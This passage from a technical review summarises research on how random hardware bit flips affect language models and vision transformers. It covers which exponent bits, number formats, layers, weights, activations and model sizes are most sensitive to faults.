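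In a separate test, faults raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% but slightly lowered the other two models' rates. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from the agents' normal variation.

### High exponent bits

The early finding that high exponent bits cause most of the harm has held in every language-model study that tested it. In experiments by Chai and colleagues on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit register changed the output in about 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for the low bits. Crashes were spread much more evenly across bit positions, because many registers hold memory addresses, where flipping any bit can cause a crash.

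Huang, Di and Li report that flipping bit 14, the highest exponent bit in the 16-bit formats, reduced the Phi model's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.79%, while flipping other bits left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The top of that range is well above the model's normal 84%, so the figures for individual bits must be noisy or come from a subset of the questions. Still, the result for bit 14 is 17.67 percentage points below the lowest of the others, a gap too large to dismiss.

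One detail may have changed. In convolutional networks, ReLU made most hugely negative weights harmless. In the mathematics tests by Sun and colleagues, about 13% of outputs were distorted when two bits flipped in a weight, apparently in Qwen2.5-7B. The chance that two random flips in a 16-bit number include the highest exponent bit is

2 ÷ 16 = 12.5%

Nearly every such flip may therefore have ruined the text, whatever the sign of the weight. Qwen3.6-27B's 11.3% rate of token storms is also close to this figure. Transformers add many results to a token's list without applying an activation function, so huge negative values can survive, as they did in the network with PReLU. But token storms were much rarer in the other two agent models, and fewer than half the weights were vulnerable in the small vision transformer that Pranto and colleagues tested.

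### Narrow value ranges

Number formats with a narrow range also tolerate bit flips better in language models. Sun and colleagues compared formats in Qwen2.5-7B and found half precision the most tolerant floating-point format and bfloat16 the least. Bfloat16 has a longer exponent than half precision, so one flip can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Versions of the model with 4-bit and 8-bit weights kept nearly all of their normal performance after two flips in a weight. Huang, Di and Li found the same order, with integers the most tolerant, followed by half precision, single precision and bfloat16.

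They also tried using 8-bit integers only in the last layer of the feed-forward part, which shrinks each token's list of numbers and had proved the most sensitive. With a fault in the first-token stage, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ rose from 79.35% to 81.74%. Without a fault, it fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. Since almost all runs are free of faults, the change would lower Phi's average accuracy on BoolQ.

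Integer weights don't guarantee protection against soft errors, as Liu and Chen's results with an 8-bit language model showed, and limiting the range of activations isn't always enough either. Xue and colleagues restricted the outputs of softmax and GELU in vision transformers, but at an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, three of the four models still lost almost all their accuracy. They had to add checksums to the matrix multiplications to recover most of it.

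### Early and late layers

The evidence that later layers are more sensitive is mixed. In vision transformers, Xue and colleagues found smaller differences between layers than in ResNets. In language models, Huang, Di and Li found that faults did the most damage in the last three or four blocks, where there is little opportunity to correct them. The effect was small. On a set of science questions, Phi's accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% for faults in the first 29 blocks, and just over 80% for faults in the last three.

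Chai and colleagues found that sensitivity peaked in early layers instead, including the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B. Those peaks may be based on few errors. The researchers injected 5,000 faults per model, and if about 1.1% changed the output, each model had around 55 silent errors spread across 12 to 36 layers. Their finding about the output layer, which scores every possible next token, is better supported because it was the most sensitive component in all six models and no later layer can correct its errors.

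Both ends of a language model may be sensitive. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* reports that deleting or swapping whole layers does the most damage at the beginning and end of the model and little in the middle. Deleting or swapping a layer is a much cruder disturbance than a bit flip, but it shows which layers can be removed with little damage.

### Weights and activations

Weights remain more sensitive than activations in most tests, again apparently because each weight is reused. Sun and colleagues traced both kinds of fault through a model and found that a wrong weight corrupted the same entry in every token's list of values, after which the error spread to all entries in the next layer. A wrong activation corrupted only one token's list, and the next normalisation step often contained the damage. On mathematics problems, two bit flips in a weight distorted about 13% of the outputs, compared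 with about 1% for two in an activation.

Huang, Di and Li found an exception that supports this explanation. Activations were more sensitive than weights when a fault occurred during the first-token stage of a multiple-choice question. On the science questions, average accuracy fell from 76.31% to 73.41% with a faulty activation and to 75.82% with a faulty weight. The model processes only one token at that stage before it has its answer, so it uses the wrong weight for only that token. When the model wrote code, it used the wrong weight for many more tokens, and weights were again more sensitive.

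Language models also keep some activations for a long time in the KV cache. Flipping a bit there reduced accuracy on the science questions by 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, less than flipping a bit in a weight did.

A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only a few of its weights for each token, because a small router chooses between many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts. Huang, Di and Li found such a model less sensitive to weight faults than a similar ordinary one, since many faults hit experts that were not in use. Sun and colleagues found the same only when the model generated text. On multiple-choice questions, their mixture-of-experts model was slightly more sensitive than the ordinary one, because an error could spread to later routers and change their choices. Each group tested only one such model, so the disagreement may reflect the models they picked.

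### Monotonic propagation

None of these studies tested whether a larger error always does at least as much harm as a smaller one, which BinFI's search for critical bits requires. Layer normalisation should disturb this relationship less than AlexNet's normalisation, which could make a larger error less harmful than a smaller one. With layer normalisation, the faulty entry in a vector of n entries levels off near √n as the error grows, so making an already enormous error larger changes little. SiLU should not be a serious obstacle either, since BinFI worked well in a small network with Swish, which is essentially the same function.

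BinFI might work for a vision transformer but fail for a language model's final answer, because a larger error in generated text might do less harm than a moderate one. The moderate error might change one important number without making the text look strange, while the larger one might change a different token that the model later corrects. Exhaustively testing a few activations in each model would be a reasonable first check.

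### Model size

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest model in the five studies is a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Sun and colleagues note that they had no access to closed models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Claude.

Within the range tested, model size had no consistent effect on the harm from a single fault. Sun and colleagues saw no trend across five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each pair crashed less and had fewer changed outputs overall, but was sometimes less reliable on individual tasks.

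Faults occur more often in larger models. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 32 billion parameters contains 512 billion bits. At the 2017 study's raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, and without error correction, about one bit in its weights would flip every 100 hours, compared with one every 26,000 hours for AlexNet. Error correction would repair nearly all of these flips, but the errors it can't repair also increase in proportion to the number of bits, and many copies of a model run at once.
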